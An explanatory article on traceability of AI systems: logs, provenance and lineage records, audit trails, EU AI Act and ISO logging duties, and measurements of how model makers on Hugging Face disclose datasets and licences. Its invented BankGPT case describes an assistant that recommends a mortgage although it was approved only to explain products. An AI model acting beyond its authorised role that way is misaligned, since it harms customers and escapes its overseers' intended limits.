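# Tracing AI Systems: Logs, Provenance Records, Audit Trails and Their Limits

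## What it means to trace an AI system

Traceability is the ability to link what an AI system did to the data, model, settings and people that produced it. It is usually needed after a complaint or an accident, when a regulator, a court or staff at the operator (an organisation that builds an AI system or puts it to use) want to know how a particular output came about. Makers of ordinary software have kept records for this purpose for decades, and AI developers have borrowed many of their tools. Tracing AI is harder because engineers can read a program's source code to learn what it does, but they mostly cannot work out a model's behaviour from the numbers it consists of. AI products also often contain parts from several companies, none of which sees the whole product.

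### A complaint about a mortgage

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented case. A retail bank wants an assistant that can answer customers' mortgage questions, estimate what they can afford and refer them to the right member of staff. Human loan officers keep the authority to lend. A model risk committee approves a language model from an outside provider and the data for training it further, which consists of old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. The bank's machine-learning team then trains the model on this data. Engineers write prompt templates (standing text sent to the model with each customer's question), choose settings that control the length and variety of its answers, and connect it to the bank's product catalogue so it can look up current rates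 and eligibility rules. They add filters against inappropriate content. Then they release the assistant, BankGPT, to some web and mobile users behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a function on for chosen groups.

Months later, a branch loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer followed BankGPT's guidance, and the underwriters then said that the mortgage it recommended did not suit the customer's income and risk profile. The bank's risk and compliance staff open a review to find out which version of the model was answering customers at the time, which prompt template it was using and who had approved the arrangement. According to Ojewale and colleagues, in many real deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads, and nobody can readily put together a timeline.

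Regulators already encourage firms to keep records of this kind. *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, covers the latest guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA suggests, among other things, that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when, but it has not made this a rule.

### Data, model and decision

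The bank's reviewers face questions of quite different kinds, which fall into three layers.

| Layer | What the reviewers need to establish |
|---|---|
| Data | Which transcripts and policy documents went into the training, where they came from and who approved their use; what rates and rules the product catalogue held on the day |
| Model | Which model the bank started from; which retrained version was answering customers in that channel at that time |
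| Decision | Which prompt template, settings and filters were active; whether the feature flag was on for this customer; who authorised the release, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix |

*Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, one of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), makes nearly the same division. It calls for datasets, processes and decisions to be traceable throughout a system's life, so that people can analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries.

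Good records in one layer do not make up for gaps in another. The bank may have every transcript it used but know very little about what the provider trained the original model on. Or it may know the exact model version but give a wrong account of what happened, because the catalogue has changed since the customer's conversation. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that operators can update the documents a system looks up without changing the model.

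Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval have argued that investigators should follow data through the whole chain of connected components, an approach they call decision provenance. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), they consider inspecting the model alone too narrow. An investigator also needs the inputs to a decision and its later effects, including where these cross between organisations.

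### Logs, provenance, lineage and audit trails

A log is a time-ordered record that software writes automatically as events happen. BankGPT's log might hold one line for each request, answer and change of settings. Provenance is where a dataset, model or output came from and what anyone did to it along the way. For the transcripts, that would include which call centre recorded them and who removed the customers' names. Lineage is narrower than provenance and covers only the chain of data and models from which a dataset or model was made. BankGPT was made from the provider's model and the bank's training data, each of which has its own lineage.

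An audit trail is a log that an organisation keeps for others to review, and that also records approvals and reasons. The bank's reviewers could learn from a log when the prompt template changed, but they would need an audit trail to learn who approved the change, why, and for which customers. Software can write the log automatically, but people have to supply the reasons.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes records *from* a system, which describe how it actually ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments, specifications and staff manuals. Many records about a system describe what should happen, and a reviewer will often want to compare them with what actually happened. Model cards and datasheets, the standard summary documents for models and datasets, are records about a system. Ojewale and colleagues class them as snapshots. Staff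 typically compile them by hand for a particular release, so they do not show what changed between releases.

Definitions of traceability vary in strictness. Ojewale and colleagues ask that an investigator be able to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Cesarano and Monperrus set a harder test, that someone be able to list and verify all the ancestors and descendants of any dataset or model.

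When a dataset or other source is faulty, investigators need to identify the systems derived from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, included 1,008 items showing the sexual abuse of children. Developers had used the dataset to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. The Observatory recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. No software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could automatically produce a list of those models.

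### How one model descends from another

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A base model is one that others build on. Training one from scratch takes so much data and computing power that few organisations do it. Most make a derived model from a finished base model.

Fine-tuning, which the bank did with its transcripts, is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. It can change all the model's weights, or leave them unchanged and produce a small add-on file called an adapter. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained with, so a record that names the adapter but not the base model's version is of little use.

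Distillation is training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The new model derives from both the older model and the dataset used to prompt it, but need not contain any of the older model's weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models into a new one, with no further training. In the simplest case, each new weight is a weighted average, *w* = α*w*₁ + (1 − α)*w*₂, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the matching weights of the two original models and α, between 0 and 1, is the first model's share. Operators also compress models by storing the weights at lower precision. This can change the answers, and the compressed copy often keeps the original's name.

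An outsider can sometimes check the origins of ordinary software by rebuilding it, because the same source code and tools can produce the same file, bit for bit. This check doesn't work for a trained model, because two runs of the same training procedure end with different weights. Rounding errors depend on the order in which parallel processors add numbers, and the differences grow over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made during training, which nobody can recreate afterwards, is the only authoritative account of how a model was made.

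### Fingerprints and names

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash completely. A digital signature is a code that shows which key holder approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The bank could use these to show that the weights on its server are the ones its committee approved. It could also chain the hashes of successive log entries to make later edits to the log detectable. But a hash identifies a file without showing how the file was made. If an attacker corrupts a training run inside a legitimate company, the resulting file still has a valid hash, and the company's own systems may well sign it.

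Many records identify a model by name instead, and a name can stop matching what it labels. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a software operation whose release record had every hash right, although the release name had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. Azarang also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or running AI models and agents. By default, none recorded a hash-based identity covering the model version, instructions, tools and settings together. On 16 of the 27 platforms for models and agents, the default was a label that points to a fixed version number but can later point to a different one.

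Tracing is harder when the model runs on another company's servers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has offered several successive models under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. A bank that logged every call to "deepseek-chat" would not know from the name alone which model had answered. All nine providers in the study also offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list matching general names to the dated versions behind them. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one its safety documents described.

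### From records to accountability

Most people who want traceability want it for the sake of accountability. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) explains the connection. Accountability is a widely shared goal that gives engineers little to work with, but they can derive software requirements from the principle of traceability. Kroll drew up such requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the available tools, and found that the tools don't meet all of them.

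Kroll's notion of traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it, and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Suppose the bank could produce the exact model version and prompt template but could not say whether anyone had meant BankGPT to recommend products or only to explain them. The bank would then know how BankGPT produced the bad advice, but not whether the assistant had overstepped its role or had done what the bank set it up to do.

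Accountability is also a relationship in which one entity answers to another, as Kroll (2020) describes it in earlier slides. Chappidi and colleagues, who follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, call the two sides the actor, who owes an account, and the forum, which receives the account and can respond to it. For BankGPT the actor is the bank, and the forum might be its compliance department or a financial regulator. The bank would use its records to prepare the account. An audit trail gives the order of events, but people have to work out which of them caused the harm. Ojewale and colleagues, who propose an audit trail as the remedy for cases like this one, accept that the bank would still have to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why this customer received bad advice.

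### Four views and three questions

Making AI systems traceable has broad support, but there is much less agreement on who should hold the evidence and how far to trust it.

Some would rely on records that the law requires operators to keep, because operators can see prompts, settings and approvals that outsiders cannot. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires automatic logging in high-risk systems.

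Others want records that outsiders can verify, because an organisation that keeps its own records can also alter them. They propose signatures, chained hashes and fingerprints deposited with third parties, so that readers can check for changes without having to trust the operator.

Others take a more technical approach and would test the model itself. They assume that a model's weights and answers carry traces of the data and parent models it came from, which an investigator may be able to detect even where the operator's records are missing or false.

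Critics hold that even well-kept records do not bring accountability on their own. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) warns of traces that later readers cannot interpret, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites survey reports of staff who adjusted or falsified the records they kept for accountability.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether an investigator can reconstruct a past decision from its log, given that the same model may answer the same input differently on the same settings. The second is whether a model's origins remain traceable after someone retrains it. This matters most to those who rely on tests, since retraining may erode the traces they look for. The third is whether origins remain traceable when operators combine systems. An answer to a bank's customer may then depend on a provider's model, the bank's documents and perhaps another company's filter, and each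 organization keeps records that the others cannot open.

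## The case for records kept by operators under legal duty

Only the operator sees the whole process behind an AI system's output, so many accountability researchers want operators to record that process as it happens. EU legislators have made much of this record-keeping a legal duty, and standards bodies are working out what the duty requires of engineers.

Ojewale and colleagues use a second invented case to show how much depends on the operator. A group of hospitals uses an assistant called NoteAssist to draft visit summaries and follow-up plans, which doctors must check. Some months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results, and finds that many of the doctors had used NoteAssist. The office needs to know which version and template produced the drafts, and how often doctors accepted them almost unchanged. A researcher with a copy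 of the model might discover that it sometimes omits a follow-up, but only the hospitals' own software could have recorded whether anyone was reading the drafts.

Developers already keep many records voluntarily. Their experiment-tracking tools store datasets, code versions and test results, but according to Ojewale and colleagues, these tools serve developers' needs and often omit who approved a change and why. Operators also have little incentive to fill the gap, because they pay for the records now and the people most likely to use them later are complainants and regulators. A legal duty imposes the same cost on competitors and can give an authority the right to demand the records.

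### Automatic logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. The bank that built BankGPT for its own customers would be both. Most of the record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and systems in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so BankGPT's status would depend on its intended purpose. An assistant that judges what a customer can afford might count as high-risk, while one that only explains mortgages probably would not.

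In the text that the European Commission publishes online, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a "substantial modification"
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
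- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

All three purposes concern supervising the system as a whole. A log kept for them may well help explain an individual decision, but Article 12 does not list that as a purpose.

The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. These logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could use them to identify the image, the database and the officers who confirmed the match. The list does not include the version of the matching software or the score it required for a match. It also covers only inputs that produced a match, so it would do little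 to explain why the system missed someone.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law in particular may require a different period. The Commission's summary of Article 26 shortens this to "at least six months", which leaves out the first condition and the exception. The duty covers only logs under the company's control, so a bank that sends its questions to a model on a provider's servers would not have to keep the provider's internal logs. Banks must also keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires of them.

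Companies may find it harder to retrieve logs than to adopt a policy for retaining them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Documentation and training summaries

Logs describe a system in operation. The Act relies on technical documentation to describe the system's design and training. Under Article 11, the provider must complete this documentation before release and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may give the information in a simplified form.

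Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. The provider must describe where the training sets came from and how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. It must identify the model's version and its relation to earlier ones, describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how it modified them, and list the relevant changes it made over the system's life. It must also state the system's intended purpose and the reasons for the main design choices, which would help answer Kroll's question of whether a system did what its makers meant it to do. The responsible staff must date and sign the test reports, which gives an investigator some names, but Annex IV does not require a signature on each later change to a prompt or setting.

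Providers must keep documentation much longer than logs. The software company Flux Point Studios points out that Article 18 requires them to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. If someone complains two years after an incident, the provider should still be able to show how it built the system, but it may have lawfully deleted the log of what the system did that day.

Companies that build general-purpose models, such as the provider of BankGPT's base model, have separate duties under Article 53. They must document how they trained and tested the model and give this documentation on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. They must give companies that build on the model less detailed information, but enough for those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. Trade secrets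 limit what they have to pass on. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or downstream companies, but they must still publish the training summary. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A bank that builds on an open model could therefore have the weights but receive less documentation than a bank that rents a closed model.

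Of these records, the public summary could have helped most in the LAION-5B case. If every developer who used the dataset had named it in a published summary, the Stanford researchers could have listed the affected base models. They would still have needed other records to find the models later derived from those base models.

California has a comparable law, Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including for systems released since 2022. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected them. Developers can give the number of data points as a general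 range. The AI company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that compliance would force it to give away trade secrets. California's law covers more companies than Article 53, because it also applies to developers who substantially modify someone else's system, but it sets no penalties of its own. Neither law gives the public a way to check a summary against the data.

### When the duties begin

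The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Legislators explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies.

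| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging and documentation for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and documentation for high-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Documentation and training summaries for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The same for general-purpose models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 |

The last date comes from Article 111, which also contains a large exception. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, unless its design then changes significantly. If at least one unit qualifies, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. If BankGPT counted as high-risk and the bank launched it in November 2027, the bank could run it for years with no logging duty under the Act, as long as it did not significantly change the design.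 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over some companies, mainly those that build both a general-purpose model and the system that uses it. The Office can order them to keep any data and documents it needs to assess compliance. It can fine them for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until they answer. These powers are a large part of the case for legal duties, because they let a regulator demand records that a company could otherwise stop publishing once they became embarrassing.

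### What the logging standard requires

Article 12 does not specify which events to log. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, are preparing a standard on this subject, ISO/IEC 24970. Under the draft they circulated in November 2025, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an organisation identifies which events bear on its system's risks and logs those. It must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, and specify how the system behaves when logging fails, for example when the log's memory is full. A reviewer who finds no entry for an event can then at least check whether the system would have logged it.

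The draft sorts the triggers for logging into three groups:

| Source of the trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Signs of bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, model drift (a change in performance over time) |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits |

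VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what logs should record: error codes and their severity, the steps the system took to recover, and whether it notified the user or passed the problem on to someone. Entries should also carry timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft requires timestamps accurate enough for the type of event, and recommends that entries follow the order of events where technically feasible.

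The organisation also has to decide who may read, write and delete logs. It need not keep every log indefinitely, but it must keep legally required logs in persistent storage with secure backups. Outside parties may access logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will keep the logs confidential and delete them when no longer needed.

Much of this is better suited to a machine that breaks down than to an assistant that gives bad advice. When BankGPT recommended the wrong mortgage, it probably produced no error code, and the answer may have looked like any other. The bank would have a useful log entry only if it had chosen to log ordinary requests and their outcomes. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that logging costs money and can slow the system down.

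The European standard prEN 18229-1 is meant to give providers a legal benefit in the EU, whereas following ISO/IEC 24970 alone would give them none. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, which the European one ties to the AI Act. Once the EU cites such a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. According to VDE, prEN 18229-1 refers to the ISO/IEC text and adds provisions on monitoring by deployers, instructions for use and remote biometric identification.

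Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft, and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. The European standards catalogue StandICT still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, and another catalogue gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for its European edition. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months between publication and the first deadline, in December 2027.

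### A full audit trail

The law and the draft standards focus on what the system did. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that also covers what people decided, from choosing training data to handling complaints. Their design has three layers, called capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small pieces of software called emitters send out a structured record whenever something relevant happens, such as the end of a training run or a change of prompt template. People enter their own decisions through a separate tool, as one of three types of event. An approval authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or a wider release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls, for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for instance that the bank holds a licence for its data. Each event record includes the person responsible,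 the reason, any conditions and references to supporting documents.

The store layer keeps all these events in one sequence, to which software can add but which it should never rewrite. Each event contains the hash of the one before it. In the prototype, the hash of event *i* is

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the content of the event and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first event has no predecessor and uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. If someone later edits an event, its hash no longer matches the one in the next event. A person who controls the whole file could recompute every hash from that point on, and the design therefore allows for signatures and for anchoring, in which the operator deposits the latest hash with an outside party.

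Auditors work in the use layer, where they can recompute the hashes, retrieve all events for one model or release, compare two versions, and export a selection as evidence. The system can also log the auditors' access.

All events share the same core fields. Here is how the bank might record an emergency exception, with invented details and shortened hashes:

```
event_id:       evt-0412
timestamp:      2026-05-06T08:55:00Z
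system:         governance-tool
actor:          duty risk manager
event_type:     RiskWaiver
model_id:       mortgage-ft-3
dataset_id:     (none)
deployment_id:  bankgpt-web
details:        Template P-8 may go live without a suitability
                test until 20 May. Reason: P-7 quotes expired
                rates. See ticket 4471.
prev_hash:      e81d...
curr_hash:      5b20...
```

A signature is optional. The fields that identify the model, dataset and deployment allow a reviewer to join this entry to others from quite different tools. A short trail for BankGPT, leaving out the hashes and all other customers' conversations, could look like this:

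| Date (2026) | Actor | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Data team | DatasetRegistered | Call transcripts, version 4, without customers' names |
| 4 March | Model risk committee | Approval | Permits the base model and transcripts for mortgage support |
| 9 March | Training software | FineTuneEnd | Produces mortgage-ft-3 from the base model and transcripts |
| 16 March | Testing software | Evaluation | mortgage-ft-3 with template P-7 passes the suitability test |
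| 18 March | Head of digital channels | Approval | Permits release to 10% of web users, to explain products but not recommend them |
| 18 March | Release software | DeploymentCompleted | mortgage-ft-3 goes live with template P-7 |
| 6 May | Duty risk manager | RiskWaiver | Permits template P-8 without a test until 20 May |
| 6 May | Release software | ServingConfigChanged | P-8 replaces P-7 |
| 27 May | Serving software | InferenceResponseMetadata | Hash of the answer to the customer, with a pointer to the full text in a restricted log |
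| 14 September | Compliance officer | IncidentOpened | Branch loan officer passes on the complaint |

The reviewers can now establish in a few minutes that the customer was talking to mortgage-ft-3 with template P-8, a week after the waiver expired. The trail contains no test of P-8 and no further approval. The March approval shows that the bank meant BankGPT to explain products, not recommend them, so the advice went beyond its role. The reviewers would still need the conversation and interviews with staff to learn why BankGPT gave this advice and why nobody acted when the waiver expired.

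Article 12 does not expressly require entries for the two approvals or the waiver, although these entries identify a failure of control. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that regulators or industry bodies could close such gaps with profiles, which add compulsory fields and rules to the common format. A profile for high-risk systems might, for example, require an approval before any release. The six-month minimum for keeping records may also be too short. If no other rule applied, the bank could delete the entry of 27 May at the end of November, and it would be gone by the time a customer complained at Christmas.

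To show that the design is practical, Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source software library. Developers can attach it to a common training tool with a few lines of code. A second component logs hashes of requests and answers, and can store the text as well. Risk and compliance staff can record approvals, waivers and attestations through a command-line tool without changing the application's code. The prototype covers only part of the design and lacks encryption and access controls, which a bank would need. A busy system could generate millions of entries, and auditors would need better search tools than the prototype's simple filters.

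Ojewale and colleagues did not test the prototype with auditors. They leave to later studies how auditors and regulators would use such a trail, and whether developers behave differently when they know one exists.

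## How the origins of data and models are recorded, and how often

The audit trail entry for BankGPT's training run lists a dataset and a base model, but a reviewer needs other records to find out where each came from. Developers have several kinds, from prose documents to cryptographic signatures. Nearly all of them rely on the maker of the dataset or model to supply the information, and researchers have recently measured how often makers do.

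### Datasheets and model cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, an idea borrowed from the electronics industry, where even simple components come with a sheet of specifications. The people who made a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its training and test data, its performance for different groups of people and its known limitations.

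Both formats have room for reasons and judgements, which software cannot log, but makers often complete these documents after the work is over. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such documentation turns a series of improvised decisions into a "clean, linear narrative". A datasheet also describes the dataset as a whole, so an investigator could not use it to check whether a particular photograph was included.

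Model cards became common because Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, uses each card as the model's front page. The card can begin with a few optional machine-readable fields, including the licence, the training datasets and the base model.

### A provenance graph

PROV is a general vocabulary for recording where things came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published it in 2013. PROV has three basic categories. An entity is a thing in a fixed state, such as one version of a dataset. An activity, such as a training run, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity.

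Suppose the bank removes duplicates and outdated passages from its call transcripts and mortgage policies, then fine-tunes the base model on what is left. The history of the released model, mortgage-ft-3, looks like this, with time running from left to right:

```
transcripts-v4 --+
                 +--> filtering --> training-set --+
policies-v2 -----+                                 +--> training --> mortgage-ft-3
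                                    base-model ----+
```

In PROV, the bank would write it as a list of statements, which point back in time from each product to its sources (the notation here is slightly simplified):

```
used(filtering, transcripts-v4)
used(filtering, policies-v2)
wasGeneratedBy(training-set, filtering)
wasDerivedFrom(training-set, transcripts-v4)
wasDerivedFrom(training-set, policies-v2)
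wasAssociatedWith(filtering, data-team)

used(training, training-set)
used(training, base-model)
wasGeneratedBy(mortgage-ft-3, training)
wasDerivedFrom(mortgage-ft-3, training-set)
wasDerivedFrom(mortgage-ft-3, base-model)
wasAssociatedWith(training, machine-learning-team)
```

PROV does not allow software to infer the statements about derivation from the other statements. The filtering program might have read the policies only to check which mortgages were still on sale, without copying any of their text into the training set. The bank therefore has to state each derivation explicitly.

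A reviewer can start from mortgage-ft-3 and follow the statements back to both source datasets and the team that filtered them. Software can also search forward from a dataset. If some customers in transcripts-v4 had never agreed to the use of their calls, a search would identify the training set and the model as affected. The Stanford researchers had no such graph for LAION-5B.

Software can write PROV statements while each step runs, or people can write them afterwards. The standard provides no way to check that they are true. If the data team forgets to mention policies-v2, the rest of the graph still looks complete. The graph above doesn't identify the transcripts that the filter removed. To identify them, the bank would have to keep the filter's code or a list of deletions. The graph also stops at the base model, unless the provider has published its own graph.

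### Dataset versions and experiment trackers

A statement about "transcripts-v4" is of little use if someone later changes the file with that name. To avoid this, versioning tools such as DVC (Data Version Control) identify data by its hash. For a folder of transcripts, the tool hashes every file, lists the hashes with the file names, and then hashes the list. The team saves this final hash alongside its code and keeps the data in separate storage. Anyone with access to both can later retrieve the exact version and check that nothing has changed.

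Software computes the hash that identifies each version of a dataset, but engineers decide when to save a version. A hash doesn't show where the data came from or how much two versions differ. Reordering the same transcripts could change the hash as thoroughly as replacing them all. LAION-5B consists of captions and links to images, not the images themselves, so a hash of the links would stay the same if website owners replaced or deleted the pictures. It could not establish what a developer had downloaded on a given day.

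Experiment trackers, such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, record training runs. An engineer adds a few lines to the training code, and during the run the tracker saves the settings, the code version, the measured performance and often the finished model. Engineers may have to log the dataset themselves, and some record only the location of a file whose contents can change. A run started without the tracker leaves no entry. The records normally stay inside the company.

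### Bills of materials and signatures

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use, for example, to find which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The one for BankGPT would list mortgage-ft-3, the base model, the training set and the software that runs the assistant.

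The two main formats for these records are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0. It describes a model and a dataset as separate elements and connects them with a relationship such as "trainedOn". CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5. It treats each model as a component, to which the maker can attach a model card and a list of datasets.

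A model's maker can write its AI bill of materials by hand or use a generator. The generator collects information from the model's public page, so it cannot list a dataset that the maker never named. Other tools work during training. One of them, AIBoMGen, records the datasets, software environment and file hashes, then signs the result, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026).

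Model signing links a set of model files to the person or company that released them. A large model often consists of many files, so the signing program lists them all with their hashes in a manifest, which the maker signs. Someone who downloads the model can detect any file that has changed or gone missing, but cannot learn from the signature what went into the training. If the bank fine-tunes or compresses a signed model, the original signature does not cover the new files, and their link to the original model depends on what the bank records.

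### What makers on Hugging Face disclose

The best-known early measurements come from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace public datasets back to their sources. In 2023 they audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in over 70% of cases and had error rates above 50%. They later extended the work to speech and video, and covered nearly 4,000 datasets. They did much of this by hand, searching papers and websites, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to reconstruct a record that the maker did not leave.

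*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) is a much larger count, covering the metadata of all 1,922,385 models that Hugging Face listed on 8 August 2025.

| Information in the metadata | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one base model | 568,496 | 29.6% |
| At least one training dataset | 136,890 | 7.1% |

The audit does not separately count models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name, so its figure for base models is not a rate of compliance. Most developers start from a finished model, so many of the other 70% probably do have a parent, but these numbers are not enough to calculate how many.

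The figure for datasets is easier to interpret, because every model depends on training data at some point. Still, a merged or compressed model may have had no training of its own, and its maker could reasonably rely on the parent model's card to list the datasets. Many uploads are also experiments that nobody else uses, and only 7.7% of the models had received a "like" from another user.

Jewitt and colleagues also examined the 152,246 models that had at least one like or were ancestors of a model that did. They could link 39,942 of these, about 26%, to an identifiable dataset, counting datasets declared by an ancestor, which is a better record than for models overall. Of the 12,514 different dataset names in the metadata, the researchers could not match 2,321 to an actual dataset, and they note that model makers often gave incomplete names.

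They then searched for licence files, which set out the terms of use and often identify the rights holder. They searched only complete chains, in which they could follow a dataset to a model and the model to an application on GitHub, the main site for sharing software code.

| | Number in complete chains | No LICENSE file |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 3,338 | 96.5% |
| Models | 6,664 | 93.4% |
| Applications | 28,516 | 39.8% |

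These datasets and models are unusually traceable, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of Hugging Face. Most makers give a licence, but only as a label in the model card. A label such as "MIT" identifies the terms but not the work's owner, so anyone who builds on the model has no copyright notice to pass on. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Jewitt and colleagues examined 462 datasets and models with permissive labels from the 15 verified organisations with the most followers, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Only seven included both the full licence text and a copyright notice.

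The researchers searched for licences by file name, which could have missed some. When they compared this method with full scans of 1,089 repositories, they found it had missed every licence in only 2.2% of the models and 1.4% of the datasets. They think the design of the sites explains much of the difference. On GitHub, developers expect to see a LICENSE file in the main folder of every project, whereas Hugging Face treats the licence as an entry in the card.

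### What a generator can find

Erfan and colleagues approached the same problem in July 2026 by trying to produce a bill of materials for every widely used model. From a snapshot of 2,942,466 models on Hugging Face, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads and ran OWASP's generator on each. Because the generator wrote these bills, not the models' makers, they show how much a program can assemble from what the makers published.

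The generator also gives each bill a completeness score out of 100:

score = *P* × Σᵢ *W*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is the number of fields filled in category *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of fields in that category and *W*ᵢ is its weight. The model-card category has a weight of 30, external links have 10, and the other three categories have 20 each. *P* is a penalty for missing important fields. The average was 54.3 and the highest score was 68.7. But the average is flattering, because 20 points come from technical fields such as the file's format and serial number, which every bill contained. The individual fields are more informative.

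| Field | Share of 97,940 bills |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The share of models with a named dataset is more than five times the 7.1% in Jewitt and colleagues' count, most likely because the models chosen were popular ones, which publishers have more reason to document. A link to research also seems to matter, since 65% of the models with a paper had a named dataset, compared with 35% of those without a paper.

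Erfan and colleagues warn that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear. Many model cards have a section on intended use, so the absence of that field from all 97,940 bills probably reflects what the generator can extract. Almost every bill contained a description of the model, but in all except 211 it was placeholder text. A company that required suppliers to provide a bill of materials, and checked only that the file was valid, could collect thousands of files that contain very little information.

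### Why lineage is hard to trace

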